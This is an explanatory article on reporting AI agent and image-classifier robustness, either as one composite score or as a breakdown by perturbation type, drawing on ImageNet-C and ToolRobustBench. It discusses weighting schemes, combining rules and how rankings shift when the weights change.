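# One robustness score or a breakdown by perturbation type: reporting how AI agents cope with disturbed conditions

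## What a composite robustness score is made of

An AI agent is a language model that works through software tools. It reads a user's request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the result, and continues until it has finished the task. Benchmarks for agents report a success rate, the share of test tasks that an agent completes. Many benchmarks measure this rate with clear requests and tools that respond as documented. Robustness is the degree to which the success rate holds up under worse conditions, which researchers create deliberately to measure it.

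Suppose a user asks a booking agent for a flight to New York on Friday morning. A tester can reword the request, rename the fields in the airline's search tool, or make the booking server time out on the first call. Each of these is a *perturbation*, a controlled change to an agent's inputs, tools or environment, made to test whether the agent still succeeds. A *perturbation family* groups perturbations of the same kind, such as reworded instructions or tool failures. A *subtype* is a narrower category within a family, and *severity* is the strength of a perturbation, usually set at one of a few fixed levels. The *clean score* is the agent's success rate on the same tasks without perturbation.

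*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark for agents that call tools, sorts perturbations into four families by where they enter: the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output, or the runtime environment. The families contain 14 subtypes, each at light, medium and heavy severity. A *breakdown* reports results separately for each family or subtype, while a *composite score* is one number computed from several families.

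Much of the theory of composite scores comes from work on ranking countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares composites to mathematical models and attributes their construction more to the modeller's craftsmanship than to accepted scientific rules. Building a robustness score requires four choices: which perturbation families to include, how to put their results on a common scale, how much weight to give each family, and what rule to use to combine them.

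### Families and scales

Benchmarks group perturbations into families differently. ToolRobustBench has four families, while *AgentPerturb* (2026) has twelve and pairs every clean run with one perturbed run from each. Benchmarks also classify the same perturbation differently. A change in the format of returned data counts as an infrastructure failure in *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a change to the environment in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and a tool-output perturbation in ToolRobustBench. An agent that handles format changes poorly therefore loses points in a different category each time, and each category also covers a different set of other perturbations.

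Sorting perturbations into types already weights them. If a test has six subtypes of timeout and two subtypes in each of three other families, averaging all twelve subtypes at once makes timeouts half of the score, though they are only one family of four. The OECD warns of this imbalance. Zheng and colleagues avoid it between families by first averaging within each family across the three severities, then taking the plain mean of the four family scores.

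The second choice, the scale, can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose rewording lowers one agent from a clean score of 0.90 to 0.72, and another from 0.50 to 0.45. The first agent is far ahead on raw success, but it looks worse when measured by the drop from the clean score, which is 0.18 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second. The ratio of perturbed to clean success also favours the second agent, 0.90 to 0.80. Someone who needs flights booked would still want the first agent. Drops and ratios measure only how much success an agent loses under the disturbance, so an agent with a low clean score can do well on them.

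Ratios do have a use where raw scores are not comparable. *AgentPerturb* draws on two benchmarks, one of which gives partial credit for partly correct work while the other counts end-to-end success, so it divides by each model's own clean score before comparing across them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also uses the ratio. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, caps it at 1:

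$$R_{prompt} = \min\left(\frac{Acc_{para}}{Acc_0},\ 1\right)$$

Here $Acc_0$ is accuracy on the original prompts and $Acc_{para}$ is accuracy on paraphrases. Because of the cap, an agent gets no extra credit for scoring higher on the paraphrases than on the original prompts. Chance variation in the perturbed run can therefore lower the score by its full amount but can't raise it above the cap.

Another approach rescales the results for each perturbation family relative to the agents being compared. Min-max normalisation gives the worst agent 0 and the best 1, while standardisation gives each result's distance from the average in standard deviations. Both can exaggerate trivial differences. If every agent scores between 0.93 and 0.97 on reworded requests, min-max stretches that 0.04 gap across the full range from 0 to 1. With either method, adding an agent to the comparison can also change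 the other agents' scores.

### Nominal and effective weights

A family's *nominal weight* is its share in the composite's formula. Most composites use equal weights, often because nobody can defend any others. The OECD points out that equal weighting is still weighting, and it regards all weights, including those derived statistically, as ultimately value judgements.

The nominal weight need not match a family's influence on the ranking. Go back to the agents that all score between 0.93 and 0.97 on reworded requests, and suppose that under timeouts they range from 0.20 to 0.90. An equally weighted mean of the two families will rank them almost exactly as timeouts alone would. A family's *effective weight* is the share of the differences between agents' composite scores that the family in fact causes. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give a formula for it from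 the psychometric work of Stanley and Wang:

$$e_f = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,\ w_f s_f)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}$$

where $C$ is the composite score, $s_f$ the score in family $f$ and $w_f$ its nominal weight.

Their illustration is a university dean who takes the plain average of three indicators: publications, teaching, and office hours with administration. Let the three be uncorrelated, and let publications have seven times the variance of either of the others. Publications then get an effective weight of 78 per cent and the others 11 per cent each, on nominal weights of a third. (For those two the paper prints 0.016, on a squared-correlation measure that should agree with this one here. It looks like a slip, since the three shares have to add up to one.)

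Even when all three indicators have the same variance, correlation between them changes their effective weights. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the effective weight of publications falls to 23 per cent and the other two rise to about 39 per cent each. Two perturbation families that test nearly the same skill would reduce the effective weight of a third in the same way. The OECD calls this double counting, but it also cautions against reducing weights because of correlation alone, since two correlated measures may still represent different things. Paruolo and colleagues stress that effective weights can also be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares of the differences.

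### The combining rule

Two hypothetical agents are tested on four families of perturbations, each with a weight of 0.25. Agent X scores 0.80 in all four. Agent Y scores 1.0 on reworded requests, renamed fields and garbled tool output, but 0.20 under timeouts. The table gives each agent's composite score under four rules for combining the family scores.

| Rule | Formula | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
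| Weighted mean | $\sum_f w_f s_f$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | $\prod_f s_f^{w_f}$ | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Harmonic mean | $1 / \sum_f (w_f / s_f)$ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | $\min_f s_f$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |

For Y, the mean is 3.2/4, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.20, and the harmonic mean is 4/(1 + 1 + 1 + 5), where 5 is the reciprocal of 0.20.

The mean is a *compensatory rule*: strength in one family offsets weakness in another. Y beats X by 0.20 in three families, which exactly offsets the 0.60 by which it trails under timeouts. The minimum allows no such offsetting, and the geometric and harmonic means allow some. The OECD illustrates this with two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) applies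 the mean and the minimum to single tasks, with one formula that averages success over all perturbations and another that averages each task's worst outcome.

The stricter rules have drawbacks. The minimum ignores three quarters of the results in this example, and it exaggerates bad luck. If X is tested on 25 tasks per family, its four measured scores will scatter around 0.80 with a standard error of 0.08, and the lowest will average about 0.72 even though X has no weak family. The geometric and harmonic means fall to zero if the score for any one family does. With only ten tasks in a family, an agent with a true success rate of 5 per cent will score zero more often than not.

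A cruder method is to set a *floor*, a minimum result that an agent must reach on one measure whatever its other results. An operator who requires at least 0.50 under timeouts rejects Y and can then rank the remaining agents by their means.

One agent *dominates* another if it scores at least as well in every family and better in at least one. It then has the higher weighted mean under any positive weights. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the weights. Y leads if timeouts carry less than a quarter of the weight and trails if they carry more.

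### Weighting by exposure

One principled way to choose the weights is by how often each disturbance happens. An *exposure weight* is the share of real use in which a given kind of disturbance occurs, and a mean with these weights estimates the success rate users will see. If timeouts affect 2 per cent of Y's traffic and Y handles everything else perfectly, its expected success rate is 0.98 × 1.0 + 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.984. On a flaky network where timeouts affect 40 per cent of requests, Y's rate falls to 0.68. X's rate is 0.80 on both networks, provided its clean score is also 0.80. Which agent is better therefore depends on the network, and the plain mean, which rates them equal, is right only where timeouts affect a quarter of the traffic.

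Few people know these shares. A benchmark's designers work for many deployments, most of which they will never see. An operator can count timeouts in a server log but can't count "reworded" requests, because users have no standard wording to depart from. The shares also shift when a supplier changes its interface. Disturbances can also occur together, as when a request is vague and the server is slow. Zheng and colleagues found that results for single families of disturbance did not explain how agents failed when two families were combined. An exposure-weighted sum of single-family results cannot reflect this.

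Even perfectly accurate frequencies would not account for how much harm each failure does. A booking agent that misreads a reworded request may only make the user ask again, but one that mishandles a timeout may pay for the same ticket twice. Suppose timeouts make up 2 per cent of traffic, and a failure there does $k$ times as much harm as any other failure, which counts as 1. Y's expected harm per request is 0.016$k$, since it fails only on timeouts. X's is 0.196 + 0.004$k$. Y's expected harm is lower until $k$ reaches about 16. Above that, X's is lower, even though X fails on one request in five and Y on fewer than one in sixty.

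### What each form is good for

One argument for a composite score is that people have to choose between agents. Someone picking one agent out of forty needs a ranking, and a buyer who scans four columns and then picks has also weighted them, without writing the weights down. A composite makes the weights explicit, so others can dispute them. It also makes progress easier to follow from one version of an agent to the next, provided that the formula stays the same. Finally, a composite is more precise than the score for a single family of perturbations. With 25 independent tasks in each of four families and true success rates of 0.80, each family score has a standard error of 0.08, while their mean has a standard error of 0.04. A gap of 0.10 between two agents is smaller than the standard error of that gap in a single family, but nearly twice the standard error of the gap in the composite.

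The OECD quotes both defenders and opponents of aggregation. The opponents would report only the separate indicators because they regard any weighting as arbitrary. For agents, a more practical reason to report separate scores is that an engineer can't tell what to repair from Y's composite score of 0.80, but can from its score of 0.20 under timeouts. *ReliabilityBench* describes the opposite profile, an agent that copes with faults but fails on paraphrases. The two agents need different repairs and suit different deployments. An operator with a breakdown can also apply weights that fit its own traffic and costs, which is impossible with only the composite because the breakdown can't be recovered from it.

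A composite score is worst at showing rare, severe failures. If one perturbation family has an exposure weight of 2 per cent, a fall in its score from 1.0 to 0.20 lowers the total by 0.016, which most readers would take for noise. The OECD lists among the drawbacks of composites that they can disguise serious failings, though it links this danger to opaque construction. It wants builders to break the finished index down into its components and show what drives it.

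Publishing a score adds a further complication because developers want good scores. *Goodhart pressure* is the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people gain by raising it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that he proposed his law in 1975, after monetary measures had broken down once central banks adopted them as targets. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the ways this happens with benchmarks include training on data that contains the test items, reporting selectively, and tuning to the raters' tastes. The amount of harm seems to depend on the gap between measure and goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which continuing to raise the measure damages the goal. The gap in that case is heavy-tailed,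 meaning that extreme mismatches are not vanishingly rare.

The combining rule affects which families developers try to improve. Under the plain mean, raising any one family by 0.10 adds 0.025 to the composite, so a developer does best to work on whichever family is easiest to improve. Under the geometric mean, Y gains 0.07 by lifting its timeout score from 0.20 to 0.30, while X gains only 0.02 from the same improvement in one of its families. This encourages developers to work on an agent's weakest family, an advantage the OECD also sees when countries are scored. A breakdown can also influence what developers work on, since one who trains on exactly the published families can raise every column without making the agent any steadier under disturbances that the benchmark left out.

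## ImageNet-C: an early composite score and the methods tuned to it

Researchers in image classification were competing to improve a composite robustness score several years before the agent benchmarks described above appeared. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "toucan". ImageNet, long the field's standard test, measures the share of photographs that a classifier mislabels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released ImageNet-C, which repeats the test on damaged photographs and combines the results into one number. Many later papers also reported the results for each type of damage, so readers can trace where the improvements came from.

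### Fifteen corruptions and one number

Hendrycks and Dietterich call each kind of damage a corruption. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). Four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). The four groups are perturbation families, and the 15 corruptions are their subtypes. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 damaged versions of each ImageNet validation image.

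The composite is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. It counts mistakes, so lower is better. For each corruption $c$, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ at the five severities $s$. The tester then divides this sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network, because some corruptions hide an object more than others do. The result is the corruption error, $CE_c$, and the mCE is the average of all 15:

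$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}} \qquad\qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} CE_c$$

ResNet-50, the network that most later papers tried to improve, mislabels about 32 per cent of images with altered brightness, averaged over severities, while AlexNet mislabels 56.5 per cent. The ratio, 0.57, is ResNet-50's corruption error for brightness, which papers print as 57. Its other corruption errors go up to 89, for frosted glass, and its mCE is 76.7. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition.

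Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on both damaged and clean images (23.9 per cent against 43.5 on clean ones), but damage raises its error slightly more. They conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better general accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

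### The weights hidden in the baseline

The mCE gives each of the 15 ratios the same weight, but it does not give the same weight to each mistake. Write $E_c$ for a classifier's error on corruption $c$, averaged over the severities, and $A_c$ for AlexNet's. The formula then becomes

$$mCE = \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{1}{15\,A_c}\,E_c$$

so a point of error counts for more wherever AlexNet made few mistakes. AlexNet's error is lowest on brightness, at 56.5 per cent, and highest on impulse noise, at 92.3 per cent. Removing one percentage point of error on brightness lowers the mCE by 1/(15 × 0.565), or 0.118 points. Removing one on impulse noise lowers it by 1/(15 × 0.923), or 0.072 points. The point on brightness is worth 63 per cent more.

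The same calculation for all 15 corruptions gives each family's share of the total weight:

| Family | Corruptions | Share by count | Share after dividing by AlexNet's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Blur | 4 | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| Weather | 4 | 26.7% | 27.6% |
| Digital | 4 | 26.7% | 29.7% |

Noise has a smaller share of the score than the other families because it has only three corruptions, and dividing by AlexNet's error reduces that share further because AlexNet did worst on noise. Averaging within each family first, as Zheng and colleagues do for agents, would have given every family 25 per cent.

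The grouping is open to dispute. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists brightness as a digital corruption, while the original grouping counts it as weather. Moving it changes the breakdown by family but not the mCE, which averages all 15 corruptions. In the original grouping, ResNet-50's corruption error averages 69 on weather and 77.5 on digital corruptions. With brightness moved, both averages are about 73, so the model no longer appears weaker on digital corruptions.

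Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one with 100 per cent error, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates. That is true if the aim is only to put corruptions on a similar scale, but the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a companion benchmark with smaller images. They compared an ordinarily trained network, which served as the baseline, with one trained on adversarial examples, images altered on purpose to fool it. Adversarial training raised average accuracy under corruption from 77.3 to 81.0 per cent, but it also worsened the mCE from 100 to 108.

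Two corruptions show how this happened. Adversarial training cut the error on impulse noise from 45.7 to 31.2 per cent but raised the error on brightness from 5.1 to 13.0 per cent. In a plain average, the gain of 14.5 points outweighs the loss of 7.9. The mCE instead divides each error by the baseline network's error on the same corruption, which gives corruption errors of 68 and 255 per cent, so the gain lowers the mCE by about 2 points and the loss raises it by about 10. A point of error on brightness counted nine times as much as one on impulse noise because the baseline network made so few mistakes on brightness.

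### Training with noise

Noise was an attractive target on ImageNet-C because models had so much room to improve on it, despite its low weight per point. ResNet-50 mislabels about 76 per cent of images with impulse noise and 24 per cent of clean images. Closing that gap would lower its mCE by about 3.8 points, while closing the gap on brightness would lower it by only about 1. Adding altered images to the training data, called data augmentation, is also simple with noise, which takes only random changes to the pixels.

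Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise and tested it on 12 of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Accuracy rose by about 25 points on each of the three noise corruptions, including from 44.9 to 69.6 per cent on Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell from 57.2 to 47.4 per cent under fog and from 44.5 to 35.8 per cent under altered contrast. The average over the 12 corruptions rose from 50.9 to 57.4 per cent, but nearly all of the increase came from the three noise corruptions. The other nine gained only 0.3 points on average, because losses on some offset most of the gains on others.

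Yin and colleagues propose an explanation based on Fourier analysis, which splits an image into patterns of different frequency. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Random noise has more of its energy in the high frequencies than ordinary photographs do, and fog and contrast changes act mainly on the low ones. A network trained on noise learns to disregard fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

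To test this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total strength to CIFAR-10 images, confined to different frequency bands. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples, but those networks did far better in the high-frequency bands. The account works less well for training on low-frequency noise. When they trained a network on artificial noise with the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their content in the low frequencies.

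Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got better results from training with noise. They started from a trained ResNet-50, continued its training with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch, and tuned the strength of the noise. With the best single strength, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 49.4 per cent. Since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions, they also reported the average without the noise family. This rose from 42.3 to 47.1 per cent, so part of the gain extended to other kinds of corruption. Accuracy on fog still fell, but only by about 2 points, compared with 10 in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The clean images in each batch may account for some of that difference.

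They also trained a version on exactly the five noise strengths that ImageNet-C uses for its Gaussian corruption. Its mCE was 65, the same as that of AugMix, which combines several chains of ordinary image edits. The table gives the average accuracy for each corruption family, in per cent, calculated from Rusak and colleagues' rounded figures for each corruption.

| Training method | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
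|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
| AugMix | 65 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| Gaussian noise at the test's strengths | 65 | 65.3 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 61 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 55.8 | 55.0 |

AugMix is better in three families, and noise training is better in the noise family by 25 points. Without the noise family, AugMix leads by 50.4 to 45.2 per cent. A user whose cameras shake should prefer AugMix, and one who works in very poor light might prefer noise training, but neither can choose based on mCE, which is 65 for both methods.

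The last row is the best method that Rusak and colleagues found. A second network learns to generate the noise that most confuses the classifier, and the training data also include photographs redrawn in artistic styles. This method beats AugMix by 4.3 points on the full benchmark but by only 0.2 points without the noise family. Noise therefore influenced the rankings much more than its nominal weight of 20 per cent suggests. By the effective-weight formula from the previous section, noise accounts for about 54 per cent of the differences in mCE among the 13 networks in Rusak and colleagues' detailed table. Nine of those networks had trained on some form of noise, so the results differed most on that family.

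### Corruptions the methods had not seen

A stricter approach is to keep the test corruptions out of the training data. AugMix does this by excluding edits such as contrast and brightness changes. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed why this may not be enough in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. In one experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with various simple edits, none of which was a blur, then tested them on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric edits did much better than one trained on clean images. The training procedure overlaid several edited copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid.

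Mintun and colleagues then measured this kind of similarity for many edits at once. They represent an image edit $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. Their *minimal sample distance* compares a training method with a corruption:

$$d_{MSD} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\,[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of the edits that the training method produces, and $\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]$ is the average representation of the corruption. The measure uses the closest edit in the sample rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When networks were trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, their error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

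They calculated this distance for 512 training methods, made from every combination of nine basic edits. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods whose edits were closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it. Brightness was an exception. AugMix and two other published methods followed the same general trend, which suggests that their gains came partly from edits that resembled the benchmark's corruptions.

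An earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this account. They trained networks on all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C but one and tested them on that one. Accuracy on speckle noise rose from 70.4 to 93.5 per cent when the network had trained on the other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog, which had fewer similar corruptions in the training data, rose only from 90.0 to 90.6 per cent, although it also had less room to improve.

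Mintun and colleagues tested how far the published gains extended by building replacement test sets, CIFAR-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar. They generated a wide range of new corruptions and kept those least similar to the originals by their measure. Wang and colleagues list ten for ImageNet-C-bar, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. Methods designed to improve robustness did significantly worse on the new sets. Some still beat ordinary training, and the amount of improvement that carried over varied by method. Because the new corruptions were chosen to be unlike the old ones, the test is demanding and doesn't estimate how the methods would do on the damage users typically meet. The results still show that a lower mCE can overstate a method's gain in general robustness.

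*ImageNet-D* (2024) reports a starker result on synthetic images made with diffusion models. Four augmentation methods, including AugMix, had a lower mCE than the baseline network but did about as well as it or worse on the synthetic images.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) compares methods across several kinds of change in the images and finds none that helps with all of them. It introduces DeepAugment, which produces new training images by distorting an image's internal representation in a neural network. Together with AugMix, DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 53.6. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the objects, the combination had an error of 53.2 per cent, against 62.8 per cent for pretraining on ten times as much data. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, pretraining did better, with 11.4 per cent accuracy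 against 3.9 per cent for the combination. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks coped with some natural changes but were much more sensitive to a change in where the photographs came from.

### The case for the benchmark

The composite score did let researchers compare progress. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set of corruptions partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking favourable results, and the mCE immediately showed that some fixes were too narrow. When they ran a noise-removal filter on the images before classification, the mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also blurred images that had no noise. Results on noise alone could have made the filter look like an improvement.

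Some of the progress was also broad. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix has a lower corruption error than the original ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, so it scores better however the corruptions are weighted. The losses that Yin and colleagues found therefore came from particular training methods and are not an unavoidable result of making a model more robust. Readers can check this comparison only because the results for each corruption appear beside the mCE.

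Hendrycks and Dietterich also foresaw that researchers might train networks on the test corruptions. In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they say that networks should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discourage the practice and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. They also supplied four extra corruptions for development work, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

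The rule was hard to apply. Rusak and colleagues trained one network on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions, and its average accuracy on the test's three noise corruptions rose from 27 to 54 per cent. On the other 12 it rose by only about 2 points. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, broke the rule by accident. They used AutoAugment, a ready-made set of training edits, and learned afterwards that its CIFAR-10 version included changes to brightness and contrast, which are both in the test. They disclosed this and warned against comparing those results with other papers. Yin and colleagues had removed the two edits before testing with AutoAugment.

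Comparisons between papers also require the same images and the same baseline. An ordinary ResNet-50 with about 76 per cent accuracy on clean photographs scored 57.2 per cent under fog when Yin and colleagues tested it and 45.8 per cent when Rusak and colleagues did. The first group applied the corruptions in memory, while the second used the compressed files that Hendrycks and Dietterich had released. The 11-point gap, on nominally the same corruption, is larger than many of the improvements these papers report.

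### Use in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have more often added test sets alongside ImageNet-C than changed its formula. In an updated survey covering work up to 2024, Wang and colleagues still define the mCE in the original way, but with an unspecified baseline in place of AlexNet. They test popular networks on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take account of scene depth. Readers can then see whether a network that does well on the familiar corruptions also does well on others.

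In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) adapt ImageNet-C to test *steering* rather than to rank classifiers by robustness. Steering means changing a network's internal representation of an image while the network runs. They treat a corruption as a concept that a steering method should remove. Because they add the corruption themselves, they have a clean copy of every image and can check whether steering restores the network's performance to its level on that copy. They also measure collateral damage, the harm that the same intervention does to images without the concept.

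## ToolRobustBench: how much the ranking depends on the weights

ImageNet-C's weighting depends partly on the errors of an old network. ToolRobustBench has no such baseline, and its overall score is the plain mean of four family scores. Zheng and colleagues publish all four for each of the seven models they tested, so readers can reweight them and see which models swap ranks. The earlier *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only two families, user noise and tool noise.

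### One tool call, disturbed at four points

Zheng and colleagues released ToolRobustBench in August 2026. It runs on small simulated tools that always give the same output for the same input, and the main experiment uses 16 of them. In one task, a user asks for the metro route from a hotel to an expo, not only the travel time. The agent has to choose the route calculator over a similar tool that estimates travel times, fill in the origin, destination and mode of transport, and return the result, a 9-kilometre trip that takes 22 minutes.

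Tool-interface perturbations rename the tool, make its description less clear or make it resemble another tool. User-intent perturbations make the request indirect, vague, cluttered or self-contradictory. Tool-output perturbations rearrange the returned data, delete parts of it, insert wrong values or add competing results. Runtime perturbations simulate an unavailable service, conflicting attempts or a misleading error message. In the tool-output and runtime families, the agent makes its call, receives the altered result and must give a final answer from it without making another call.

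An attempt succeeds only if the tool, the arguments and the final result are all correct. In the runtime family, the agent must also judge what went wrong and whether to retry. Each model attempted 48 tasks for every combination of the 14 subtypes and three severities, plus 48 clean tasks per family. That makes 2,208 records per model and 15,456 in all. The models come from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Alibaba (qwen-plus) and Google (the two Gemini models).

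| Model | Clean | Tool interface | User intent | Tool output | Runtime | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.785 | 0.568 | 0.745 | 0.766 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.809 | 0.512 | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.984 | 0.856 | 0.781 | 0.503 | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| qwen-plus | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.802 | 0.380 | 0.713 | 0.706 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.979 | 0.900 | 0.748 | 0.481 | 0.637 | 0.692 |
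| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.783 | 0.319 | 0.616 | 0.669 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.964 | 0.889 | 0.700 | 0.420 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Average | 0.979 | 0.918 | 0.773 | 0.455 | 0.688 | 0.708 |

Tool output is the hardest family for every model, and it has the largest gap between the highest and lowest scores, at 0.249, about twice the gap in any other family. Each family has a nominal weight of 25 per cent, but by the effective-weight formula from the first section, tool output accounts for about 44 per cent of the differences in overall score, runtime for 32, user intent for 15 and tool interface for 8.

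### Pairs that trade places

Zheng and colleagues do not vary the weights. The calculations below use their published family scores, which they round to three decimals, so the thresholds could be off by about half a percentage point.

The closest pair near the top is gpt-5.4-mini, at 0.712, and qwen-plus, at 0.706. On tool output gpt-5.4-mini leads by 0.123. On the other three families together qwen-plus leads, with a mean of 0.815 against 0.782. Let $w$ be the weight of tool output, and let the other families share the rest equally. The two models tie when

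$$0.123\,w = 0.0337\,(1 - w)$$

which gives a $w$ of about 21.5 per cent. Below that weight, qwen-plus ranks third and gpt-5.4-mini ranks lower. Nothing in the benchmark favours 25 per cent over 20, so the published order of these two models is close to arbitrary.

At the bottom of the table, deepseek-v4-flash leads gemini-2.5-flash by 0.005. It is 0.101 behind on tool output but 0.040 ahead on the mean of the other three families, so it loses its lead if the weight of tool output rises above about 28 per cent. Claude-sonnet-4-6 stays first and deepseek-v4-pro second whatever the weight of tool output, as long as the other families share the remaining weight equally.

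These thresholds also depend on how the remaining weight is divided. Averaging all 14 subtypes directly, instead of averaging within families first, gives tool output a weight of 4/14, or 28.6 per cent. This is just past the threshold at which deepseek-v4-flash should fall behind. It stays ahead because user intent also has four subtypes, so its weight rises to 28.6 per cent too, and deepseek-v4-flash leads there by 0.083. The change does not alter the order of any of the seven models.

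The overall score also gives each of the three severity levels a weight of one third. Averaged over the four families, gpt-5.4-mini beats qwen-plus by 0.90 to 0.84 on light perturbations, is about level with it on medium ones (0.744 against 0.747), and falls behind on heavy ones (0.49 against 0.53). Its third place therefore comes entirely from the light perturbations. In the paper's separate leaderboard column for heavy perturbations, gpt-5.4-mini drops to fifth, behind qwen-plus and deepseek-v4-flash.

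Chance could also explain the overall gap between these two models, which is 0.006 with a standard error of about 0.014. Their gap on tool output is 0.123 with a standard error of about 0.03, which is far too large to be chance. Both standard errors are rough because they assume independent records, and the same 48 tasks recur throughout. A composite is usually more precise than any one family score, but here the tool-output score distinguishes the two models better because their strengths lie in different families and nearly cancel in the mean.

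### Which pairs no weights can reverse

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that the order of two items ranked by weighted mean holds under every possible set of weights only if one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every component. In the ToolRobustBench table, 7 of the 21 pairs of models meet this condition. Claude-sonnet-4-6 dominates gpt-5.4-mini, deepseek-v4-flash and both Geminis, and deepseek-v4-pro dominates gpt-5.4-mini and both Geminis. For the other 14 pairs, some set of weights reverses the published order.

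Foster and colleagues also measure how much reweighting a comparison can take. Let $g$ be the leader's advantage in the composite, and let $h$ be the largest advantage that the other alternative has on any single component. Their measure is

$$r = \frac{g}{g + h}$$

with $r = 1$ under dominance. It gives the share of the total weight that a critic can take proportionally from all components and move anywhere without reversing the order. The table applies it to models next to each other in the ranking.

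| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Overall gap | Next model's largest lead | Weight that can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | deepseek-v4-pro | 0.018 | 0.024 (user intent) | 42% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | gpt-5.4-mini | 0.037 | none | 100% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | qwen-plus | 0.006 | 0.075 (tool interface) | 7% |
| qwen-plus | gemini-2.5-pro | 0.015 | 0.101 (tool output) | 13% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | deepseek-v4-flash | 0.022 | 0.058 (tool interface) | 28% |
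| deepseek-v4-flash | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.005 | 0.101 (tool output) | 5% |

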